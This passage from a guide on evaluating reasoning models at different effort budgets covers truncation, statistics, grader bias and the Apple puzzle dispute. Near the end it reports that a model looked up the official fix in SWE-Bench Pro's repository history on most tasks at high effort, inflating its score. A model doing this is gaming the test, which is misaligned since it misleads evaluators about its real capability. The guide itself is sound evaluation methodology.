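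Two other changes made the cause harder to find. One was a bug that, from March 26 to April 10, repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The model could still reason at each step, but it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. A normal token count for the latest response would not have ruled out this problem.

On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. On one evaluation in a broader set run later, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

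None of these changes affected developers who called the models directly through the API. In late March, one person could have correctly found that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse in Claude Code, while another correctly found no change through the API. Anthropic says its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

A similar change happened in ChatGPT around the time of the car-wash question. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally reduced Extended as well. It made another small cut to Standard on February 3 and restored Extended on February 4, according to OpenAI. Someone who tested Extended on February 2 and again on February 5 would have given the same model two different budgets under the same label.

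The same product can also give different users different models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, free and Go users have had GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT's chat since October 2026, while most paying users have had GPT-6 Sol. In the default presets of ChatGPT's separate Work mode, some paying users may see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort where others see GPT-6.1 Sol at the Light setting.

### What to log for every response

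- The date and time, the model requested, and the exact version that answered, if the provider reports it.
- The provider and any gateway or product in between, with its software version and the user's subscription plan where relevant.
- The effort and thinking settings requested, with "not set" for any left to the default.
- The settings applied, as far as the evaluator can establish them, and any warnings.
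- The reasoning tokens and total output tokens, with "unknown" for any count the provider does not report.
- The full system prompt, the full conversation up to that point, and the complete response.
- The output cap and the reason the response ended.

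## Separating cut-off and misread answers from wrong ones

An evaluator who logs why each response ended can see which apparent errors are unfinished answers. If the score counts unfinished answers as wrong, a model can score lower at high effort than at low effort just because it reasons for longer.

### How more effort can lower a score

Suppose an output cap of 1,000 tokens covers both reasoning and answer, and the answer takes 50 tokens. At low effort, a model never needs more than 600 reasoning tokens, so it finishes every question and gets 70% of them right. At high effort, it needs more than 950 reasoning tokens on 40% of the questions, and those responses hit the cap before the answer is complete. It finishes the other 60% and gets 90% of those right, so its score is 54%.

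If the model would get 75% of the interrupted questions right with a larger cap, its true score at high effort would be 84%. An evaluator who sees the score fall from 70% to 54% may instead conclude that extra reasoning makes the model worse. Leaving out the unfinished responses gives 90%, which is too high because the questions that need long reasoning tend to be harder.

A partial answer can be more misleading than a blank one. If a response to the car-wash question is cut off after "Walking takes under a minute, but", a program that searches for the first option mentioned will record "walk".

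*How we almost wrote off 3 models as broken* (Vystartas, 2026) describes a benchmark run with a cap of 300 tokens, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 10%. Its responses used exactly 300 tokens and contained no visible text, and the provider listed "length" as the reason they ended, meaning they had reached the cap. With reasoning switched off, the score was 75%. However, Vystartas gives that score for Kimi K2.6, so the newer version may account for some of the improvement.

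Switching reasoning off left room for the answer, but the resulting 75% is a score for the model without reasoning. Raising the cap instead would have shown how well it does with reasoning.

MiniMax's model went from 15% to 60% on the same benchmark, also with a change of version. Vystartas used a setting that hid the model's reasoning but didn't stop it. The model still wrote about 400 hidden tokens, more than the original cap allowed, and needed a cap of 2,000. It scored 97.2% on the tasks it completed, and Vystartas calls it the best model on the benchmark when it works. Like the 90% in the example above, the 97.2% excludes unfinished tasks, which made up 40% of the total and may have been the hardest.

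Even a very large token cap can be too small. *Make No Mistakes*, a 2026 experiment, tested Claude and GPT models at different effort levels with short requests such as "Make a modern to-do app. Single HTML file. Make no mistakes." At max effort, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku each used all 128,000 allowed tokens on thinking in all six tasks and never started the file. Each model ran each task only once, but all 18 results were blank, which is unlikely to be chance. Sonnet 5.5 did the same on two of the six tasks even with reasoning nominally off.

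The experimenter could not have raised the cap, because Anthropic's API allows these models at most 128,000 tokens. A developer who sends the same request at max effort will probably pay for a blank response, so this is a real failure at that setting, but it is hardly evidence that the models can't write a to-do app. The experimenter gave the models a second try at the same effort, using an Anthropic feature that shows the model a countdown from 110,000 tokens. The site labels the second tries and keeps the blank results beside them.

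### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute over unfinished answers concerns a study by researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and they chose four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
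- Checkers Jumping: make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding and jumping. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move. A program then replayed the moves, and a single illegal one made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They analyzed 25 responses at each puzzle size, with a cap of 64,000 tokens.

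On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the collapse, although most responses were well below the token cap. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models faced a fundamental limit in reasoning.

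### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the Apple study's test. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and according to The Decoder, Lawsen later explained that it was a joke, which many readers had taken for a serious rebuttal despite its many mistakes. But the reply is right that the Apple study included River Crossing puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A model that correctly answered that such a puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

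In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They replied that the main finding stands because most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is correct only for the largest towers. At about 10 tokens per move, a single list of moves needs this much room:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
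| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No correct Tower of Hanoi answer for 13 or more disks fits under a cap of 64,000 tokens, so failures at those sizes are not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes. Failures at 12 disks are doubtful evidence too, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, and two lists of that length don't fit. At eight disks, however, the cap leaves room for 25 lists. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that the model rewrote the whole list after every move. In the revised version, Lawsen drops that assumption and acknowledges that accuracy collapses well before the limit.

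The position of the first error is the best evidence that truncation didn't cause these failures. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks at about move 40 or 50 of 255. Hitting the length cap cuts a list short but doesn't make the earlier moves wrong, so an illegal move early in the list is the model's own mistake.

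Some models may also have cut their own answers short. Lawsen cites one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model* quotes an informal rerun in which Claude Sonnet, above about seven disks, stated the algorithm and gave its solution without working through individual moves. This could explain why the reasoning became shorter as the puzzles grew. It also makes the failures harder to interpret, because a model that skips the working may make mistakes it would otherwise avoid.

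Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. The models evidently knew the method, but Shojaee and colleagues point out that this textbook program was probably in the models' training data. Writing it is also a different ability from carrying out hundreds of moves without an error.

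### What the reruns found

Asking for only one or a few moves at a time did not prevent failure in two studies, which suggests that the length of the answer was not the main problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still began to fail at around eight. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse either.

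The River Crossing results were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved even one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, the same capacity Shojaee and colleagues had used for those numbers of pairs. It had little trouble with three pairs, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the failure on that 11-move puzzle.

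The sudden drop in the Tower of Hanoi scores may be partly a result of all-or-nothing scoring. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small inaccuracies build up inside the network as a repetitive task gets longer, until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula gives accuracy a from the task's length c and two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly go. When q is 2, it reduces to

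a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If a model solves five disks 99% of the time and c is proportional to the number of moves, the formula predicts 67% at six disks, 24% at seven and 7% at eight. The score falls steeply even though there is no point at which the model stops being able to reason. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three reasoning models with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of their eight tasks well but failed completely in one case.

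Models can carry out far longer solutions when software checks each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a Tower of Hanoi problem into single moves. For each move, the software samples several answers, discards suspect ones, and continues until one answer leads by a set number of votes. Twenty disks take just over a million moves, so even 99.99% accuracy per move would leave practically no chance of success without these checks. The result shows what a model can do within a system that catches its errors, but not that it could solve the puzzle in one response.

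The output cap and the impossible puzzles therefore explain failures at the largest sizes, but not the collapse at eight disks, where the models of 2025 did make mistakes. It is much less certain that those mistakes show a fundamental limit on reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues themselves call the puzzles a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. A test would be more informative if it recorded what kind of mistake the model made. *LEAD* (2026) does this by having the model give the position after every move, which separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

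### Why interrupted high effort is not low effort

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found large differences between high-effort runs that stop after 300 tokens and low-effort runs of the same length, even though the high-effort runs have used no more reasoning.

One study tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For each low- or medium-effort run that finished, it cut the reasoning of a high-effort run on the same question at the same token count. It then closed the reasoning in both runs and checked which option the model gave the highest probability. The completed lower-effort runs were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. The gap was almost the same when the model wrote out its answer.

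This comparison favors lower effort because it stops both runs as soon as the lower-effort run finishes. To find out where the advantage came from, Carlon and colleagues also stopped every run at 512 tokens. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B was 19.0 points more accurate at low effort than at high effort. In 74% of the pairs, the low-effort run had finished while the high-effort run was still reasoning, and those pairs contributed 15.8 of the 19.0 points. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed 3.2 points, which could be chance. Low effort did better mostly because it finished sooner, and high effort could be more accurate when allowed to finish.

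The effort setting also changes how the model reasons from the start. A simple classifier could identify the setting from only the first 64 reasoning tokens 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. At lower effort, the model started calculating sooner and mentioned fewer alternative approaches. On the car-wash question, a model at high effort might first compare walking time and fuel, and only then consider where the car is. If an evaluator interrupts it before that point and forces an answer, it may well answer "walk", even though it would have reached "drive" a few sentences later.

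Carlon and colleagues forced an answer from every interrupted run. Under an ordinary output cap, an interrupted run may return no answer, so high effort could look even worse on a normal test. If a product imposes a limit of 512 tokens, that is a fair reason to prefer low effort, but not to conclude that high effort makes the model less capable.

Stating the limit in the prompt does little to prevent truncation. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B that it had at most 512 reasoning tokens, it stayed within the limit in only 1.9% of runs on the science questions. It used a median of about 3,740 tokens, compared with 3,925 when told the limit was 16,384. Asking it to be very concise and reach a usable answer quickly worked somewhat better. On MMLU-Pro, this raised accuracy with a 512-token cutoff from 59.7% to 63.5%, though the gain at 2,048 tokens was too small to be sure of.

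### Sorting responses before scoring them

Before calculating a score, an evaluator can sort the responses like this:

| What the log shows | How to record it |
|---|---|
| An error code and no response | Failed request; fix it and rerun |
| No visible text, ended at the cap | Cut off while reasoning |
| Part of an answer, ended at the cap | Cut off while answering |
| A normal ending, but an abbreviated answer | Incomplete |
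| A complete answer that the program can't read | Extraction error; read it by hand |
| A complete, readable answer that is wrong | Wrong |

The failed requests are the easiest to fix. Every call to Google's Gemma 4 returned an error in Vystartas's first run because the script used the wrong model name and an unsupported setting. After Vystartas corrected both, the 31B version scored 80%.

A model that writes twenty moves and then "the pattern continues" has a normal finish reason, so the evaluator also has to check whether the answer is complete. The program that checks the moves should record an illegal move separately from a list that is correct but incomplete.

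Extraction errors can affect one condition more than another. In one test by Carlon and colleagues, the program could read 99.5% of Qwen3-14B's answers under one prompt and 97.5% under another, while measured accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only responses in the requested format. Such a filter can also change the score if long puzzles produce more abbreviated or malformed answers. Reporting how many responses the filter removed at each puzzle size would let readers judge its effect.

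A forced choice hides unfinished reasoning because it always produces an answer. A model that has worked nothing out will still be right about a quarter of the time with four options, and about half the time with two, such as "walk" or "drive". Evaluators should therefore label forced answers and report them separately from those the model reached on its own, as Carlon and colleagues recommend.

In the example with a 1,000-token cap, 54% of high-effort answers are right, 6% are wrong and 40% are cut off. The score for what users get under that cap is 54%, because an unfinished answer is no use to them. As a measure of capability, the result shows only that the model would score between 54% and 94% if it had enough tokens to finish, depending on how many of the cut-off answers would have been right.

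A larger cap can narrow that range, but the evaluator should rerun all the questions with it. Rerunning only the cut-off responses takes less compute, but it replaces the model's longest attempts with fresh ones. If long attempts fail more often than short ones on the same question, the new score will be too high.

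## Running the same questions at several budgets

An effort sweep has to stay within one model, because a comparison between models mixes the effect of the budget with everything else that differs between them. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, models that used more reasoning tokens tended to pass fewer tasks, with a correlation of about −0.70 across ten models. But when the researchers raised the effort level within each model, five of the ten did significantly better, four stayed about the same and one did worse.

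Sorting one model's answers by length is no better. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong, even among those that finished well below the token limit. But this may only be because models reason longer on hard questions.

### Setting up the sweep

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the main comparison, the scoring rules and the analysis.
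2. Choose questions that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.
3. Fix the model version, system prompt, wording, tools, sampling settings and grader, with an output cap large enough for the highest budget.
4. Choose at least three budgets and set each one explicitly.
5. Ask every question several times at every budget, in random order and in a new conversation each time.
6. Record the reasoning tokens and plot accuracy against the average number used.

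*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) followed the first step strictly, fixing the list of requests, the program that reads the answers and the statistical plan before any results were examined. Moon tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, running each problem five times with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. The calls with explicit high effort cost about one cent more on average, which suggests the two requests were not equivalent.

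It is hard to vary only the reasoning budget. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on four benchmarks at several effort levels each, but left out max effort for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its cost. On AIME 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 79.7% of the time with thinking off but only 72.3% at low effort, and it also did better with thinking off on graduate-level science questions. These two conditions differ in more than the amount of hidden reasoning. The "none" condition turned thinking off but apparently left Anthropic's separate effort setting at its default, while "low" turned thinking on and lowered the effort. Since effort also affects the visible answer, the model may have done more of its working there when thinking was off.

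Random order protects against changes over time. If an evaluator runs all the low-effort questions on Monday and all the high-effort ones on Tuesday, an overnight change at the provider will look like an effect of the budget.

Token counts show whether the effort setting changed how much the model reasoned. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes running Claude Opus 5 at several effort levels on choices between two options, with the thinking setting left at its default. Even at max effort, the model reasoned in only 21.8% of runs. If the model never reasoned at low effort, and reasoning raised accuracy by 50 percentage points in the runs where it occurred, a sweep like this would show a gain of only about 11 points.

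Questions with two options also need a check for position bias. If the evaluator shuffles the options, a model that always picks the first one will choose "drive" half the time, which looks like indecision. Reporting results separately for each order reveals this bias.

A sweep with only two budgets can miss how accuracy changes between them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) plots accuracy and output length at every effort setting. Both rose smoothly on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, knowledge and code. On two benchmarks for coding agents, each run with three agent programs, output length rose with each increase in effort, but accuracy leveled off or dipped at intermediate settings in most of the six combinations.

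A logarithmic scale suits such plots because each doubling of the budget takes up the same width. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how thinking changes the way models interpret words such as "some" and "or", uses log₂(B + 1) for a budget of B tokens. Adding 1 lets the scale include a budget of zero.

### Rescued and lost questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions once at low effort and once at high effort, with these results:

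| | Right at high effort | Wrong at high effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at low effort | 118 | 6 | 124 |
| Wrong at low effort | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

High effort rescued 64 questions and lost 6, so accuracy rose from 62% to 91%, a gain of 29 percentage points. To find out how precise that figure is, score each question +1 if high effort rescued it, −1 if high effort lost it and 0 if nothing changed. The gain is the average of these scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary with another sample of questions, from such differences. With b rescued questions, c lost ones and n in total, it is approximately

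SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(70 − 16.8) / 200 ≈ 0.036

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 7 points, on either side of the estimate. The estimated gain is 29 points, so the interval runs from about 22 to 36. If we repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true gain.

McNemar's test asks whether the budget made any difference at all, and uses only the 70 questions whose result changed. If the budget made no difference, each of those questions would be as likely to be lost as rescued, like the flip of a coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models on Yiddish, uses this exact version of the test. A split as uneven as 64 to 6 would arise by chance less than once in a trillion tries. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation that is easy to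 work out by hand:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 57² / 70 ≈ 46

Anything above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

In this example, treating the two runs as separate samples instead of pairing them would widen the interval only slightly, from 7 points either side to 8. Pairing matters much more when the gain is small. Suppose accuracy rises from 150 to 158 out of 200, a gain of 4 points. If high effort corrected 10 wrong answers and got 2 previously right ones wrong, the interval is about 3 points either side, and the gain is probably real. If it corrected 30 and got 22 wrong, the interval is about 7 points either side, and the gain could easily be chance. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't judge the gain from the scores alone.

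*CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical devices, reports scores at low and high effort on the same 200 questions. OpenAI's Sol scored 59.5% at low effort and 74.0% at high effort. If the questions were independent, the margin of error on that 14.5-point gain could be from 5 to 11 points either way, depending on how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

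The differences between scenes in the effect of effort may not be real, because CaveBench has only ten questions per scene. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a scene about stress in transparent material. The fall is a net change of two questions, which could easily be chance. But if the effect does differ between scenes, we learn less from ten questions about one scene than from ten questions spread across ten scenes.

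Miller recommends adjusting the standard error for such groups. The adjustment made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The same problem arises if an evaluator pads a test by rewording questions. Suppose the 200 questions in the example were 20 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the gains within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5. The interval would then widen by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 2.3, from 7 points either side to about 17.

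Comparing many effort levels also raises the risk of a false alarm. Five levels make ten pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could be as high as 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for several models on shared questions, which works equally well for several budgets. Another option is to use a stricter threshold for each comparison, as Li and colleagues did when they tested three prompts on four models. Asking GPT-OSS-120B to break the goal into steps seemed to lower its selectivity, and chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 1% of the time. With the stricter threshold for 12 comparisons, however, the drop was not significant.

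### Why one run per question is rarely enough

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time at either of two budgets, and is tested once at each, it will appear to improve with the larger budget 21% of the time and to get worse 21% of the time.

High effort may therefore not hurt performance on the six lost questions in the example. If the model is right 95% of the time at high effort on the 124 questions it got right at low effort, it will miss about six of them by chance. To check, the evaluator can run those six questions ten more times at both levels and exclude the original results, because they were used to select the questions.

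Sun, Kwon and colleagues had this problem in their agent tests, where they could run each task only once at each effort level. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. If the extra effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time. They checked their findings on another benchmark with four runs per task, and report that such reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance.

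A long series of failures can also mislead. A model with a 26% success rate fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. With 0 out of 20, that upper limit falls to about 14%, and with 0 out of 100, to about 3%.

The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "drive" in all 20 trials with the situation-task-action-result prompt. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. A further check with 100 trials, all correct, raised the lower limit to 97%.

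Detecting a change on one question takes more runs than people tend to expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80%, an evaluator needs roughly 40 runs at each budget. For a set of questions with one run at each level, the number needed is about

n = 7.8 × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the true gain and d is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction. A gain of 29 points with 35% of results changing needs only about 25 questions. A gain of 5 points with 15% changing needs about 460.

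Adding questions makes an average score more precise than repeating the same ones does. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because repetition doesn't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. With 1,000 calls at each budget level, asking 200 questions five times each would give an interval about 1.5 times as wide as asking 1,000 questions once. But the evaluator needs repeated runs to tell whether the model lacks an ability or just answers unreliably.

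Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, is a poor substitute for asking each question several times. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. On a question that a model answers with a single token, a 60% chance of being right becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. The stable answers therefore don't show how reliable the model is at its normal temperature. Hu and Wang used temperature zero so that others could reproduce their results exactly, which suits a study of token counts better than a study of reliability.

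### Second chances and reliability

A common shortcut is to rerun only the failures at a higher budget. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, whatever the budget. It fails about 60 of them at low effort, and when the evaluator reruns those 60 at high effort, it gets about 42 right. A second run at low effort would also get about 42 right, so the extra effort did not cause the improvement.

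Sun, Kwon and colleagues controlled for the benefit of a second attempt, which this shortcut does not do. Using results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, they compared three policies that each allow one retry after a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 59.6% of the time with two attempts at low effort, 76.8% with a low attempt followed by one at xhigh, and 79.9% with two at xhigh. Raising the effort on the retry from low to xhigh therefore added about 17 points.

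The apparent benefit of a larger budget can also depend on whether the evaluation uses pass@k or pass^k. If a larger budget raises the success rate on a question from 70% to 90%, then pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, rises only from 99.8% to almost 100%. But pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, rises from 17% to 59%. Someone who looks only at pass@5 would miss this large improvement, which matters to a company that needs the right answer every time.

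Average accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that is always right on half the questions from one that is right half the time on every question, since both score 50%. The first has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50%, while the second has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. The first model probably lacks something it needs for half the questions. The second can evidently produce the correct answer to every question, unless it is guessing between two options.

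Li and colleagues' results on HOB, their larger set of everyday questions, are closer to the first pattern. Models answered correctly in 84.2% of runs on average, and in all ten runs on 69.3% of the questions. If every question had the same 84.2% success rate, models would have answered only about 18% of them correctly in all ten runs. Most questions were therefore consistently easy or consistently hard for a given model, so a sweep on questions like these would probably benefit more from new scenarios than from runs beyond the first few.

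### What else moves scores

Studies of evaluation variance show that other factors can easily change results as much as the budget does. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small open reasoning models on mathematics. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

| What changed | How far scores moved | Study |
|---|---|---|
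| Random seed | 5 to 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature | up to 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computer hardware | up to 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Version of the question set | up to 3.9 points | Sun, Lin and colleagues |
| Instruction before or after the question | under 2 points | Sun, Lin and colleagues |
| Order of options or place of the right answer | mostly over 5 points | Sun, Lin and colleagues |

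The random seed is the number that starts the software's random choices, so running a test with a new seed simply repeats the test. Scores varied most between seeds on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. A sweep that runs 30 problems once at each budget could easily show a 10-point gain or loss even if the budget has no effect.

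More runs reduce this noise but don't remove it. Sun, Lin and colleagues averaged 64 runs per question, then repeated the measurement with the same settings, and the scores differed by 0 to 1.4 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. In a sweep, the evaluator can run one effort level twice. If the two scores differ, smaller gaps between effort levels may also be noise.

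Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise caused by a model answering the same question differently each time and noise caused by the choice of questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the first kind was usually larger, so averaging several runs reduced the total noise a lot. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant if the evaluator runs each problem once and doesn't pair the results by problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two budgets on one model should be at least as similar as two different models, so pairing and averaging should help when comparing budgets too.

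Published error bars may still be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 paper in which Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error is 50% too small, a reported interval of ±7 points should be ±14 points.

### Better understanding or more caution

Because a rise in right answers may reflect only more caution, the sweep also needs versions of the questions with the requirement removed, like the gift-card question. The evaluator then works out how selectivity changes from one budget to another:

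ΔS = Δp_A − Δp_R

Here Δp_A is the change in how often the model says "drive" when the car has to be there, and Δp_R is the change when it doesn't. Two invented models illustrate the difference:

| Model and effort | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, low | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| First model, high | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Second model, low | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second model, high | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

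On the usual car-wash question, both models improve by 50 points. The first model's selectivity rises by 0.48, because at high effort it recommends driving when the car is needed and still rarely does so when it isn't. The second model's selectivity doesn't change, because it now recommends driving more often to everyone, including people who only want a gift card.

Li and colleagues found cases of both kinds when they changed prompts instead of budgets. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised p_A by 0.033 and lowered p_R by 0.009, a small but real gain in selectivity. Asking it to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable left p_A almost unchanged but raised p_R by 0.31, so selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. An evaluator who tested only questions where the requirement applies would have concluded that the second prompt was harmless.

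Combining both versions into one accuracy score doesn't solve the problem. On HOB, prompting Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share of all questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on questions with a hidden requirement, which the prompt was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from questions where the requirement had been removed.

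*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides some evidence on whether extra thinking encourages a protective habit. It tests how often models put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences of two actions, running the same 285 prompts four times at each effort setting. In several models, more thinking went with less of this habit, though the size and shape of the change varied. These dilemmas differ from the car-wash question, so the result is only a reason to doubt that more reasoning always means more caution.

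CORE-100 would suit this kind of sweep because its pairs differ by only a small edit. With 100 pairs, seven runs of each version and three budgets, it would take 4,200 calls per model. In Li and colleagues' prompt experiments, which were the same size for each comparison, the intervals around changes in selectivity mostly extended 0.03 to 0.07 on either side. A similar sweep could probably detect a change of 0.1 but not one of 0.02.

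### Famous questions and leaked answers

A model that has memorized the answer to the car-wash question can give it at any budget, which makes the budget look less important than it is. If a model has memorized the answers to 60 of 200 questions and gains 30 points from extra reasoning on the other 140, the sweep will show a gain of only 21 points. The evaluator should therefore write new questions, keep them unpublished until the test is over, and report the car-wash question separately.

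Hochlehnert and colleagues retested LIMR, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, alongside the model it started from. LIMR scored 10 points higher on the 2024 AIME but about 1 point lower on the 2025 AIME. They interpret this pattern, which several such models shared, as overfitting to the older test. But the 2025 problems were also much harder for these models, which may have made a gain harder to detect.

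Leaked answers can also make extra effort look more useful than it is. In SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, the files given to the model originally included the project's history, which could contain the official fix. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, while its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, the score was 59.1% at both levels. These figures are rough because there were only 44 tasks, but most of the apparent benefit of high effort may have come from looking up the fix more often.

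### Graders that favor long answers

A language model used as a grader may score longer answers higher, and high effort often makes the visible answer longer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time at both budgets, and the grader accepts every right answer. If it also accepts 5% of the short wrong answers at low effort and 15% of the long wrong answers at high effort, the scores will be 62% and 66%, and the larger budget will seem to have improved accuracy.

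The safest solution is to have a program read a clearly marked final choice. If the answers are free text, the evaluator should hide the effort level and the reasoning from the grader. The evaluator should also check whether padding wrong answers makes the grader accept more of them. People who don't know the effort level should grade a sample from each budget too, because a grader that agrees with them overall may still be too generous at one level.

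The information given to the grader also affects the grades. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose choices a program had already extracted. When the grading instructions for both versions of a question mentioned the hidden requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the requirement no longer applied. When given only the question, the right answer and the response, it agreed with the program on all 480. In a sweep, the first set of instructions would make a model look overcautious at every budget even if it correctly told the gift-card buyer to walk.

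## When more reasoning does not help or makes answers worse

Accuracy can fall as a model reasons more, even when every answer is complete and the grader is fair. Researchers call this inverse scaling. An evaluator who tests only at the highest reasoning setting may therefore understate what the model can do.

### Simple questions that longer reasoning can spoil

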